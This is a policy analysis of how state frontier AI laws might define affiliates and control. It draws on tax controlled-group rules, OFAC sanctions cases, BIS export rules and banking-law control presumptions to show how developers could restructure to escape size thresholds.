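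The choice between "50 percent or more" and "more than 50 percent" matters for joint ventures. Suppose two unrelated companies, each with $400 million in revenue, own equal halves of a laboratory. If the threshold is "50 percent or more," both are affiliates, and their combined $800 million makes the laboratory a large frontier developer. If it is "more than 50 percent," neither is an affiliate, and only the laboratory's own revenue counts. A lower threshold can bring in more owners. At "25 percent or more," up to four unrelated companies could count toward one laboratory's size.

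OFAC can use a crude ownership threshold because it can also list companies by name, which an attorney general enforcing the state AI acts cannot do with L. OFAC warns Americans to be careful with companies in which a blocked person has a large minority stake, or which a blocked person controls by other means, because it may list them later. Some sanctions programs covered control as well as ownership; OFAC's 2014 examples were Cuba and Sudan.

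The Commerce Department used the same aggregated 50 percent test in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which it suspended that November. The law firm blog Cleary Trade Watch calls the tracing method in both rules a "light switch" because it treats a company as either fully covered or not covered at all.

### Controlled groups in tax law

Some American companies split themselves up to collect the same tax break several times. In 1973, for example, the first $25,000 of a corporation's income was exempt from a surtax, so a business divided into ten corporations could claim ten exemptions unless the law treated them as one. Until 1964, tax authorities had to examine a company's reasons for splitting. Congress then adopted a mechanical test and gave each "controlled group" a single exemption.

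The Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions and special rules* set out two main kinds of group. One, the parent-subsidiary group, is a chain of corporations under a common parent. The parent must own at least 80 percent of at least one subsidiary, and members of the group must together own at least 80 percent of every other corporation in the chain. If a parent owns 80 percent of a subsidiary that owns 80 percent of another corporation, all three are in one group, even though the parent's indirect share of the third is only 64 percent.

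The 80 percent threshold can be met by votes or by value. This helps when a company has several classes of shares, because an owner who keeps the votes but gives up most of the profits remains in the group, as does one who keeps most of the value but gives up the votes. OFAC's guidance refers to a 50 percent "interest" without specifying which kind.

Congress also anticipated that a parent might hand some shares to people unlikely to oppose it. Once the parent owns half of a subsidiary, the calculation leaves out certain other holdings, including shares held by a tax-exempt organization that the parent controls and employees' shares whose sale is restricted in the company's favour. If P owned 70 percent of L, L's employees held 20 percent under such restrictions and outsiders held 10 percent, P's share would be 70 out of 80, or 87.5 percent, and L would be in the group. AI laboratories commonly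 pay staff in shares, so a drafter who chooses a high ownership threshold should consider a similar exclusion.

A brother-sister group consists of corporations that have the same individual owners and no common parent. In its traditional form, the test has two conditions:

- Five or fewer individuals, estates or trusts own at least 80 percent of each corporation.
- The same people own more than 50 percent of each corporation, counting each person's stake only to the extent that it is identical in all of them.

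"Identical" means the smallest stake the person has in any of the corporations. Suppose two founders own two laboratories. The first founder has 70 percent of one and 30 percent of the other, and the second founder has the reverse. Together they own 100 percent of each laboratory, which meets the first condition. Each founder's identical stake is 30 percent. The total is 60 percent, which meets the second condition, so the laboratories are one group. With an 80–20 split, the identical stakes would total only 40 percent, and the laboratories would be separate.

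This test would help with some spin-offs, since the two companies start out with the same owners. If a founder owned 60 percent of P and four other people owned 5 percent each, those five would own 80 percent of both P and L, and the two companies would remain a group. But in the example group, P has many small shareholders, and its five largest might together own 10 percent. Removing the limit of five would bring L back in on the day of the spin-off, when the overlap is 100 percent, but L could leave as the shares changed hands. Someone would also have to compare the full shareholder lists of two public companies.

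The Code also sets the timing of the test, which the state AI acts do not. A corporation belongs to the group for a year if it was a member for at least half of that year's days before December 31, even if it has left by that date. The cut-off is arbitrary but avoids litigation over how long is long enough. If P spun off L at the end of June 30, 2027, L would have been a member for 181 of those 364 days, one day short of half. One more day in the group would keep L in for the whole of 2027.

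### *Vogel Fertilizer* and the limits of regulation

The Treasury tried to widen the brother-sister test by regulation, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co.* (1982). The case depended on a gap of 2.51 percentage points between Arthur Vogel's 77.49 percent stake in a fertilizer company and the test's 80 percent threshold. Richard Crain, who was not related to Vogel, owned the other 22.51 percent. Vogel also had 87.5 percent of the votes in a popcorn company, in which Crain owned nothing.

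Vogel's own holdings met the 50 percent condition, so the dispute was about the 80 percent condition, which Vogel alone did not meet in the fertilizer company. Under the Treasury's regulation, five or fewer people could reach 80 percent "singly or in combination", so Crain's shares could make up the difference even though he had no connection with the popcorn business. The company argued that only people who owned shares in both corporations should count.

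The Supreme Court agreed with the company, seven to two, and held the regulation invalid. Justice William Brennan reasoned that the statute described one set of shareholders and applied both conditions to that set. The legislative history supported this reading, because the Treasury itself had told Congress in 1969 that the same five or fewer people must own 80 percent of each corporation. Brennan also gave the regulation less deference than usual because the Treasury had issued it under a general power to make rules, and Congress had already defined the term in detail. Justice Harry Blackmun, in dissent, thought the text and history were both ambiguous and would have accepted the Treasury's reading.

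The narrower reading was easy to avoid. The Court compared the two positions using an example in which one person owns a small majority of each of five companies. Three of the companies each have a different second owner, who holds the rest, and the other two share a second owner. The Treasury would have grouped all five, but the Court's reading groups only the two that have both owners in common. A founder could therefore own 55 percent of each of four laboratories, with a different partner in each, and stay outside the test while appointing all four boards.

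The question took years to settle. The Treasury issued the regulation in 1972, the Tax Court rejected it in 1976, and federal appeals courts then disagreed until the Supreme Court ruled in 1982. Tax Notes (1988) records that the Treasury did not change its regulations to match until March 1988, and that the ruling broke up some existing groups. In 2004 Congress deleted the 80 percent condition for the tax provisions themselves, which would put Vogel's two companies in one group. Congress kept the two-part test for other laws that borrow the definition.

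An agency that enforces a frontier AI law could easily repeat the Treasury's mistake. If the statute defines an affiliate and the agency later adds a rule for combining stakes, a developer can argue that the legislature had already settled who counts as an affiliate. At the federal level that argument is stronger now than in 1982, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. It is safer to put the rule for adding stakes in the statute, or to give the agency express power to define "affiliate".

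### Options, trusts and relatives

An owner can get below an ownership threshold without giving up much, by selling shares with a right to buy them back or by transferring them to a spouse. Attribution rules in tax law cover this by treating one person as owning shares that belong to another.

Under the Code, anyone with an option to acquire shares, or a right to acquire such an option, counts as already owning the shares. If P sold 51 percent of L but kept an option to repurchase it, P would still count as the owner of all of L. This is probably the most valuable attribution rule for an AI statute, because a buyer who could lose the shares at any time has little reason to defy the seller.

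A partner with at least 5 percent of a partnership's capital or profits is treated as owning a proportional share of the stock the partnership holds, and a trust beneficiary with an interest of at least 5 percent is treated similarly. The brother-sister test applies the same rule to shareholders of a corporation, so a person who owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns 60 percent of a laboratory has 36 percent of the laboratory. Congress measured an individual's share by multiplying stakes, but it traced chains of corporations step by step.

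The Code's rule for trusts would work poorly in a safety law. In *Vogel Fertilizer*, Arthur Vogel was the trustee of a family trust that held the rest of the votes in the popcorn company. He did not count as owning the trust's shares, because the Code attributes them to its beneficiaries or, in some cases, to whoever set it up. That makes sense for finding out who enjoys the income, but a law about who directs a laboratory should count the trustee who casts the votes.

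Family rules apply only in the brother-sister test. A person is generally treated as owning a spouse's shares, unless the couple's business affairs are separate in specified ways. A founder with 45 percent of a laboratory whose spouse has 10 percent would therefore count as owning 55 percent. The shares of children under 21 also count, but those of parents, grandparents, grandchildren and adult children count only for someone who already has more than half of the company. Shares attributed from one relative are not passed on to another. OFAC's guidance contains no comparable rule for relatives.

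### Counting the group and charging the group

Other laws have borrowed the controlled-group test to protect a size threshold, and the AI acts use affiliates for the same purpose. The Affordable Care Act imposes duties on employers with at least 50 full-time employees or the equivalent in part-time staff. In an example from the IRS's *Determining if an employer is an applicable large employer*, a corporation with no employees owns two subsidiaries, one with 40 full-time employees and the other with 60. The group has 100, so both subsidiaries are subject to the law, including the smaller one, which would have been exempt on its own. The parent isn't, because it has no employees. Each subsidiary's potential liability is calculated separately.

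The split training run in the example group has the same structure. If the state acts added up computing power as the health law adds up employees, L1 and L2 would together have 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and each would owe the duties of a frontier developer. P would not owe those duties unless it used computing power itself or initiated the training.

The health law normally uses the previous year's headcount, but it also covers a company that did not exist last year if the company reasonably expects to average 50 employees this year and does. The state AI acts have no equivalent rule for revenue, so a newly founded laboratory without affiliates cannot enter the upper tier in its first year, however fast its sales grow.

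The exemption from the limit on deducting business interest is a closer match to the AI revenue test. It was available to firms whose gross receipts averaged no more than $25 million over three years, an amount that rises with inflation. The IRS's *FAQs Regarding the Aggregation Rules Under Section 448(c)(2)* explain that the law adds up related firms' receipts to stop businesses from "dividing into multiple related entities" that would each qualify. For this exemption, Congress lowered the parent-subsidiary ownership threshold from 80 percent to more than 50 percent. It evidently did not consider 80 percent essential to the idea of a group, and an AI statute with a similar purpose has no obvious reason to require a larger stake than this exemption does.

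Pension law goes further and makes the members of a group pay one another's debts. An employer that leaves an underfunded pension plan shared by several employers owes part of the shortfall, known as withdrawal liability. All businesses under common control count as a single employer, and each is liable for the full amount. The federal pension insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, applied this rule to foreign companies in *Opinion 97-1* (1997). A holding company and its American subsidiary had gone bankrupt, and the agency concluded that eight sister companies in the United Kingdom would be liable too. It said the rule was meant to prevent owners from "fractionalizing" their operations to avoid liability. The opinion is only the agency's view, and it took several pages to establish that Congress had not meant to leave foreign companies out, a point that an AI statute could settle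 in one sentence.

| Law | What it adds up | Who owes the duty |
|---|---|---|
| State frontier AI acts | Revenue of the developer and its affiliates | The developer alone |
| Employer health mandate | Employees of the group | Each member with employees, separately |
| Interest deduction exemption | Gross receipts of the group | Each firm loses its own exemption |
| Pension withdrawal liability | Nothing; the group is one employer | Every member, for the full amount |

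A drafter should decide separately whether a company counts toward a size threshold and whether it is liable. Counting a passive investor has modest consequences if the laboratory only has to publish a safety framework as a result, but much greater ones if the investor has to pay the laboratory's penalties. The ownership percentage could therefore reasonably be lower for measuring size than for imposing liability.

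Several companies can be liable for one fine, and the state can collect from whichever has money. But a duty to publish a framework or report an incident within 72 hours works less well if it falls on twenty companies, because each can assume that another will do it. For these duties, the statute needs to identify a responsible member of the group, even if the whole group is liable for the penalties.

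### What a fixed percentage gains and loses

A fixed percentage lets companies know in advance whether a law covers them, and it lets a regulator prove its case from documents. A July 2026 appeals court ruling shows how much easier a case can be to prove when it depends only on ownership. A pension fund had sued a group of truck dealerships and the affiliates that employed their workers. As the law firm Ogletree Deakins reports, the court upheld most of an $11.4 million judgment for withdrawal liability, for which common ownership is enough to make affiliates liable. It reversed a separate $1.6 million judgment for unpaid contributions because that claim also required proof of interrelated operations, common management and central control of labour relations, and the fund had alleged only common ownership.

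The tax history supports the same conclusion. In *Vogel Fertilizer*, the Supreme Court remarked, citing a tax scholar, that the objective tests had proved more effective than the older inquiries into a taxpayer's motives. It also accepted their main drawback, that a small change in ownership can change the result. When the government pointed out that the two companies would become a group if Crain bought a single share of the popcorn company, Brennan replied that an objective test inevitably has "a sharp dividing line that is crossed by incremental changes in ownership".

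A company's owners also know where that line is. When a metal company called Scott Brass went bankrupt owing withdrawal liability, two private equity funds run by Sun Capital owned all of it. One held 70 percent and the other 30, so neither reached the 80 percent that pension law requires. The law firm Weil (2019) recounts that a federal district court nevertheless put the funds and the company in one group in 2016 by treating the funds as partners. The appeals court reversed that decision in 2019. The same appeals court had earlier rejected a claim that the funds arranged the deal to evade or avoid liability, according to Justia's summary of *Sun Capital Partners III, LP v. New England Teamsters & Trucking Indus. Pension Fund* (2013).

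Another law firm, Simpson Thacher (2019), told clients that some investment funds arrange their holdings so that none reaches 80 percent, "for legitimate commercial reasons", and that the decision gave those funds some reassurance. In a 2025 case described in Jackson Lewis' *ERISA Withdrawal Liability*, a federal court in Missouri observed that owners can easily avoid the 80 percent line by dividing their stakes among several entities. A management company in that case ran the investment fund that owned the failed business, but the court still declined to hold it liable because it had no ownership stake of its own.

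A 50 percent threshold would have covered Sun Capital's larger fund but not the smaller one. It would also stop covering P once P cut its stake in L to 49 percent, however much influence P kept. A 25 percent threshold would cover P at that stake, but also many investors who have no say in how a laboratory trains its models, and P could still avoid it by cutting its stake to 24 percent.

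## What sanctions and export enforcement shows about ownership rules

One private equity firm's 70–30 split shows that owners can stay under a fixed percentage, but not how often they do so or how anyone finds out. Two federal agencies have more experience with this problem. OFAC has long applied its 50 Percent Rule and publishes accounts of the penalties it imposes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, named restricted companies one at a time for years, then adopted an ownership rule in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later.

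Five OFAC penalties involve companies or trusts that stood between a listed person and the American financial system.

| Who paid | Structure | What gave it away | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays, 2016 | Zimbabwean companies in which a listed company held at least half | Other banks blocked the payments | $2,485,890 |
| Apple, 2019 | A listed app developer moved its apps to two other companies | Apple improved its screening software | $466,912 |
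| GVA Capital, 2025 | A trust and offshore companies, with a nephew passing on instructions | OFAC learned of a planned share transfer | $215,988,868 |
| IPI Partners, 2025 | The same trust and nephew | OFAC has not said | $11,485,352 |
| A trust's fiduciary, 2025 | A family trust, with a relative who had no formal role | OFAC has not said | $1,092,000 |

### Barclays and Apple

In July 2008 OFAC added the Industrial Development Corporation of Zimbabwe to its sanctions list. Three business customers of Barclays' Zimbabwean bank became blocked persons the same day because the corporation owned at least half of each, although none of them was listed. According to OFAC's *Barclays Bank Plc Settles Potential Civil Liability for Apparent Violations* (2016), Barclays sent 159 payments worth about $3.4 million for such customers to or through American banks over the next five years.

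Nothing in the release suggests that the customers hid their owner. Staff in Britain screened payments against Barclays' electronic records, which initially had room for only one name per account. The records left out the owner even where a paper file named it, and later fixes did not solve the problem. In October 2012 American banks began blocking transfers for one of the three customers. Barclays' New York branch investigated and confirmed the ownership, but failed to enter the details in its filter properly and processed three more payments for the same customer. Other banks blocked those payments too.

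Apple's case involved a transfer of assets. In February 2015 OFAC added SIS, a Slovenian software company, and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, to its sanctions list, linking him to a steroid trafficking network. According to OFAC's *Apple, Inc. Settles Potential Civil Liability for Apparent Violations* (2019), Apple's software failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list, even though the addresses were the same. Apple also missed Stjepanovic, whose full name it had on file, because it screened only developers and had recorded him as an account administrator.

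About two months after the listing, SIS transferred some of its apps to a company incorporated a few days after the listing. That September it transferred the remaining apps to a second company, whose owner took over SIS's App Store account and entered his own bank details. No Apple employee reviewed either transfer. Apple identified SIS in February 2017 and stopped paying into that account, but it kept paying the first company for the apps it had received.

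This case resembles L's sale of model weights to N. OFAC's release does not identify the new company's owner, and OFAC did not need to prove a link with SIS, because sanctions attach to property as well as people. The apps became blocked while SIS owned them, and an unauthorized transfer did not unblock them. Similarly, if a frontier AI law attached some duties to the weights, a regulator would not have to prove that the seller and the buyer were connected.

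### The Kerimov trust

Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch, held American investments through a longer chain. A Delaware trust called Heritage owned Definition, a British Virgin Islands company, which owned a Guernsey partnership. The partnership had invested $20 million in a vehicle run by GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm. GVA's managers had travelled to Kerimov's estate in France in 2016 to get his agreement.

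OFAC listed Kerimov in April 2018. GVA then obtained a legal opinion that the Guernsey partnership was not blocked, because no listed person nominally owned half of it. The lawyers also warned that no sale of the shares could involve Kerimov, even indirectly. GVA later signed one transfer, attempted two sales and prepared a distribution of the shares, while treating Kerimov's nephew as his representative (OFAC, 2025). By April 2021 the investment was worth as much as $436 million.

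That month OFAC learned of the planned distribution and traced the shares to Heritage. In June 2022 it froze the trust, which held about $1.3 billion. GVA had given OFAC 173 documents and certified that its response was complete, but it produced about 1,300 more after OFAC gave notice of a penalty. GVA had also stated in a 2023 court filing that Kerimov "installed" the nephew to manage the investment. OFAC imposed the largest penalty the law allowed.

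IPI Partners, a Chicago firm that invests in data centres, took $50 million from Definition. Its lawyers also applied the 50 percent test and concluded that it did not have to block the account. But OFAC (2025) found that IPI had not told the lawyers that one of its senior people had met Kerimov at his estate and knew the nephew as Kerimov's representative. In the case of the fiduciary, a lawyer and former government official who helped run an oligarch's family trust, OFAC (2025) concluded that the oligarch had kept control of decisions through a relative with no formal authority.

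In these three cases, lawyers applied the ownership test to the documents they had and cleared each structure. OFAC relied instead on meetings, messages and who had to approve a sale, none of which an ownership register records.

### Sham transfers

OFAC set out this approach in its March 31 advisory, *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026). The advisory describes a sham transaction as one that conceals a blocked person's interest in property without ending it. Warning signs include a price that no independent buyer would accept, a transfer to a relative or close associate, no clear business purpose, needless complexity, timing close to a sanctions listing, evasive answers and the former owner's continued involvement. None of these signs is decisive, alone or in combination.

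In one of OFAC's examples, Vladimir Potanin, one of Russia's richest men, transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his four minor children. In another, a company that OFAC had listed for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name, with new nominal owners, and continued the same operations.

The law firm Davis Polk argues that the advisory blurs the clear line between ownership and control. Under the 50 Percent Rule, a company was not blocked merely because a listed person could direct it. Davis Polk says companies now face a broad test of all the circumstances, with no guidance on how to resolve a warning sign in their favour. It says many of the signs have innocent explanations, since rich people put assets in trust for their children for many reasons. It also objects that OFAC penalized people who had relied on legal advice.

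The objection about legal advice is weak for GVA, which ignored its lawyers' warning, and for IPI, which left out the facts that mattered when it sought advice. It is stronger for the fiduciary, who consulted several firms and had one of them investigate. The complaint about lost certainty is stronger against an AI statute, because a bank that sees a warning sign can usually decline the payment, but a developer has to know whether it must publish a safety framework.

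Some sham sales are easier to recognize. In 2023 Oleg Deripaska, a Russian aluminium magnate under sanctions, planned to sell frozen shares in a European company with help from the owner of a Russian financial firm. Within weeks the firm had a new subsidiary, which in early 2024 bought the holding company that held the shares. The U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Exposes Attempted Sanctions Evasion Scheme Connected to Russian Oligarch* (2024) announced sanctions on the firm's owner and all three companies, and valued the shares at more than $1.5 billion. Treasury could respond simply by adding the new company to its sanctions list.

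### En+ and Rusal

Deripaska had earlier been the subject of an open negotiation. When OFAC listed him in April 2018, it also listed En+, a holding company of which he owned about 70 percent, and Rusal, the aluminium producer that En+ controlled. Rusal was the second largest in the world. Aluminium prices soared, and its subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Jamaica and elsewhere faced closure. The companies asked to come off the list, and eight months later U.S. Treasury (2018) described the agreed terms in a letter to Congress:

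- **Ownership.** Deripaska's stake in En+ would fall to 44.95 percent and could not rise again. He would receive no cash for the shares he gave up, and any dividends would go into a blocked account.
- **Votes.** He could vote no more than 35 percent of the shares. A trust would vote the rest of his stake with the majority of the other shareholders. Independent third parties would vote the shares of several holders with family or professional ties to him.
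- **Board.** Eight of En+'s twelve directors would be independent of him, and OFAC vetted the new members. He could nominate up to four.
- **Monitoring.** En+ and Rusal would certify their compliance every month, hand over board minutes and audit their dealings with him.
- **Relisting.** OFAC could put the companies back on the list after a material breach.

OFAC lifted the sanctions on the companies on January 27, 2019, as International Trade Insights (2019) reported. Deripaska himself stayed on the list.

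OFAC evidently did not regard a stake below 50 percent as enough. P has a 49 percent stake in L, an exclusive licence and the right to name L's chief executive, an arrangement that would fail these terms. P would lose the votes attached to 14 percent of L's shares. It would also lose the right to name the chief executive, because En+ had to certify that Deripaska had no special rights beyond his board nominations. P could keep the exclusive licence only if an audit found that it did not give P control of L.

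It is uncertain whether the terms worked. German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* called the deal "something of a draw", because Deripaska lost money but was not fully dislodged. In December 2020 Bloomberg reported a European assessment that he had kept "significant day-to-day influence" over both companies and used their staff for his own purposes. Both companies denied it, according to The Moscow Times' *En+ Denies Sanctioned Russian Tycoon in Violation of Divestment Deal* (2020). The assessment is thin evidence, since it is known only through a press report. Still, the monthly certificates came from the companies under suspicion, and were more likely to reveal a change in the share register than an instruction given by telephone.

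### Naming Huawei's affiliates one by one

BIS's Entity List names foreign parties to which exporters may not send specified American goods and technology without a licence. Until 2025 a listing generally covered only the company it named, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying unless it was acting as a front.

In May 2019 BIS listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates. It added 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 in August 2020, for a total of 152. Each round covered companies that had been able to buy until then, and Huawei could still form new, unlisted subsidiaries afterward.

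Kharon (2025), a research company that traces ownership for compliance departments, documented a similar gap at Inspur, a Chinese technology group that BIS listed in March 2023. Tender records show that an Inspur subsidiary, which BIS had not yet listed, was receiving chip-making equipment from California, Germany and Britain as late as summer 2024. The subsidiary had supplied a laser diode to part of China's nuclear weapons research complex in 2021.

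In November 2020 Huawei also sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, outright to a new company set up by Honor's dealers and a firm backed by the Shenzhen city government. Huawei said it would keep no shares and take no part in management. Honor was not on the Entity List, and by 2021 it was selling phones with American chips and Google's apps. In August 2021 a group of Republican members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to list Honor, arguing that the sale was a way around the controls. The departments that decide on listings were reportedly split, and Honor stayed off the list.

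A 50 percent rule would not have covered Honor either, because Huawei's stake was zero. If the sale was genuine, it still served part of the purpose of the controls, because Huawei lost a large business. A safety law has a different purpose. Selling its model to an unrelated buyer would leave L worse off without making the model any safer.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS replaced naming with an ownership test in an interim rule that took effect on September 29, 2025. Its main provisions were these:

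- A foreign company faced the same licence requirements as its listed owners if they held 50 percent or more of it in total, directly or indirectly. Owners counted if they were on the Entity List, on BIS's list of military end users or on Treasury's list under certain sanctions programmes.
- If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest ones applied.
- An exporter that knew of a listed owner but could not establish the percentage had to resolve the question or get a licence before shipping.
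- A significant minority stake did not trigger the rule, but exporters had to treat it as a warning sign.
- A temporary licence gave companies about 60 days to wind down certain transactions, including some with joint ventures in allied countries.

The rule shifted work from the government to exporters. BIS no longer had to find and name each subsidiary, but a company selling a machine tool had to trace its customer's shareholders. The rule covered a new subsidiary from the day it was formed.

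After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on October 30, 2025, the United States agreed to suspend the rule for a year. China in turn suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need. The US suspension began on November 10. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason for the new date and said it had not considered the public comments on the original rule.

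The rule was therefore in force for only six weeks, all within the 60 days of the temporary licence. That is too short to show whether it reduced diversion or how listed companies would have restructured in response. Its history does show how easily an agency can suspend an ownership rule it wrote.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS requires exporters of advanced AI chips to get a licence if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, regardless of where the customer is incorporated or whether it is on a list. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that this applies to shipments anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

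A Chinese group could still rent chips that someone else had bought. BIS first required certain licence applicants, under a rule issued earlier in 2026, to list remote users whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Russia or several other countries. An interim rule in force since November 19 goes further. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

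Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a sender needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with such a headquarters or ultimate parent. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. In 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would need more than four years at their theoretical peak to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of a frontier training run.

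Two features of the rule are relevant to the split training run. The rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, meaning facilities that share resources and balance workloads as one system, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold just by using two buildings. It also covers later changes of use, even if whoever then has the chips took no part in the original sale. The state AI acts do neither of these things for L1, L2 or N.

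In advice to clients, Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. Data centres that already provided these customers with significant computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

The headquarters test would cover a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group from its first day, whatever its name. It also doesn't depend on where a company is incorporated, which matters because the listed parents of Alibaba and Tencent are Cayman Islands companies. But a company can move its headquarters, as the AI agent developer Manus did from China to Singapore in 2025. A drafter who borrows the idea of an ultimate parent also has to decide when a shareholder counts as a parent, the same question that P's 49 percent stake raises.

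### Spyware companies under new names

Commercial spyware companies sell governments software for secretly breaking into phones. They are small, and their main assets are skilled staff and knowledge of software flaws, so they can reorganize more easily than an aluminium producer.

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) draws on the think tank's map of the spyware industry from 1992 to 2024. It describes how vendors set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid export controls at home. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, reached the European market through a subsidiary outside Israel. Founders and employees also routinely move to new companies when an old one attracts scrutiny or stops making money.

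A change of name alone is a minor problem. Candiru, another Israeli vendor, registered under at least four more names between 2017 and 2020, but it remained the same legal person, and BIS listed it with its aliases in November 2021. A new company that hires the old one's engineers is a different legal person. If its founders ensure that the two companies have no shareholder in common, an ownership rule cannot connect them, whatever percentage it sets. The Atlantic Council article therefore recommends tracking key individuals as well as companies, and regulating subsidiaries, resellers and investors together.

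The article applies the same argument to AI, citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely links to the Chinese military, but export controls did not stop the sales. The article is an opinion piece and does not estimate how often relocation succeeds. For a frontier AI law, the closest parallel risk is that a laboratory's staff leave together and start a new company. Unlike a spyware team, they would have to raise money and find tens of thousands of chips before training a frontier model.

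### How much the cases can prove

Published cases include only those that OFAC discovered. More than four years passed between the Zimbabwean listing and the first blocked payment. Apple took two years to identify SIS, and OFAC took three to learn of the Kerimov share transfer. These figures leave out structures that remain undetected, so the usual delay may well be longer. Because nobody counts successful evasion, a year with few penalties could mean that evasion was rare, that it was well hidden or that OFAC had too few investigators.

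In these cases, OFAC penalized third parties (banks, investors, an app store and a trust's fiduciary) for dealing with listed persons or their property. Its releases cover screening software and legal advice in far more detail than why an oligarch chose a trust over a nominee. Four of the five cases ended in settlements over "apparent violations", so the facts come largely from OFAC's account. The cases are good evidence that a technique is possible and can last for years, but they cannot show which technique is most common or how much an ownership rule deters.

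### What applies to a few well-known AI firms

Regulated companies should be much easier to find in AI than in sanctions enforcement, where OFAC had to connect a Guernsey partnership with a man whose name was not on its papers. Very few companies can afford a frontier training run, and their suppliers, investors and former employees know who they are. To that extent, Ball and Ramakrishnan's prediction that evasion by such a firm would be obvious is plausible. But the sale of Honor was public, and officials still disagreed about what to do. If P spins off L, it will probably announce this to its shareholders, and the argument will be about whether P still controls L.

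Sanctioned people also have a stronger motive to avoid the rules than frontier developers do. A sanctioned person can lose the use of a fortune, which makes a chain of trusts worth the trouble. A frontier developer that leaves the upper tier escapes only the heavier duties and penalties of a few million dollars, which alone would seldom justify reorganizing a laboratory. OFAC's warning signs would miss the more likely case, in which duties lapse by accident during an ordinary reorganization, because a spin-off at a fair price with a clear business purpose is a genuine transaction.

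OFAC's rule also works because third parties fear penalties. American banks blocked the Zimbabwean payments because they could have been liable themselves. Under the state AI acts, a customer or cloud provider is not liable for dealing with a developer that has wrongly stopped filing, so it has no reason to ask who owns the laboratory.

The old method of naming companies worked badly against Huawei's many affiliates but may suit frontier AI better, because a regulator would have to name perhaps one or two new companies after a restructuring, not 152. A statute could let the regulator designate any company that takes over a covered developer's models or training work as a covered developer itself, after notice and with a right of appeal. That would cover N even if no ownership percentage did. N would still escape until the regulator acted, so designation works best alongside a duty to report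 a planned sale or reorganization in advance, as En+ had to do with changes to its board and ownership.

The basic ownership test belongs in the statute. BIS was able to suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal, and extend the suspension without public comment, because the rule was its own regulation. An agency that could suspend the definition of a covered developer would come under similar pressure, since several leading AI developers are important to the same trade negotiations.

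## Adding a control test for influence without majority ownership

Under a 50 percent ownership rule, P no longer counts as controlling L once it cuts its stake to 49 percent, even if it still names L's chief executive and buys everything L sells. Banking, labour and competition law cover companies in P's position with a second test, based on one company's power to direct another. This test is harder to avoid than a percentage threshold, but also harder to apply in advance.

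### Three routes to control in banking law

The Bank Holding Company Act puts any company that controls a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A controlling company faces examinations, capital requirements and limits on its other businesses, so investors care a great deal about where control begins. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), the notice that introduced the current rule, sets out the Act's definition. One company controls another if it does any of the following:

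- It holds, or can cast, at least 25 percent of the votes in any one class of the other's shares.
- It controls the election of a majority of the other's directors, in any manner.
- It exercises a "controlling influence" over the other's management or policies, as determined by the Federal Reserve's Board after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

Congress wrote the first two conditions in 1956. It added the third in 1970, out of concern that a company could arrange its investment to avoid meeting either and still direct a bank. The Board has never required complete domination, so an investor can have a controlling influence without getting its way on every important matter. A federal appeals court described the standard as "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank".

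P's 49 percent of L would meet the first condition without any need to show influence. If P's stake fell below 25 percent, whether P controlled L would be an open question. Below 5 percent, the Act presumes that one company does not control the other.

### The 2020 presumptions

For decades, an investor with between 5 and 25 percent of a class of votes had to guess how the Board would weigh its contracts, board seats and business dealings. The 2020 rule set out much of that practice in a schedule. Under *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), the Board presumes control when an investor has a given share of any class of votes and one of the links listed beside that share.

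| Share of votes | Links that trigger the presumption |
|---|---|
| 5 percent or more | A quarter of the board; directors who can make or block major decisions; the chief executive or two senior managers drawn from the investor; business worth 10 percent of the company's yearly revenue or expenses; a contract right that limits the company's discretion |
| 10 percent or more | A contested attempt to reach a quarter of the board; more than a quarter of a committee that can bind the company; business worth 5 percent of revenue or expenses, or on terms better or worse than the market's |
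| 15 percent or more | The chair of the board; one senior manager; business worth 2 percent of revenue or expenses |

The links in the lower rows add to those above them. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* explains that an investor who wants more votes has to accept weaker ties of other kinds.

Some presumptions of control require no minimum voting stake. They apply to an investor that holds a third or more of the company's total equity, consolidates the company in its accounts, or has a management agreement that gives it significant influence over core business decisions.

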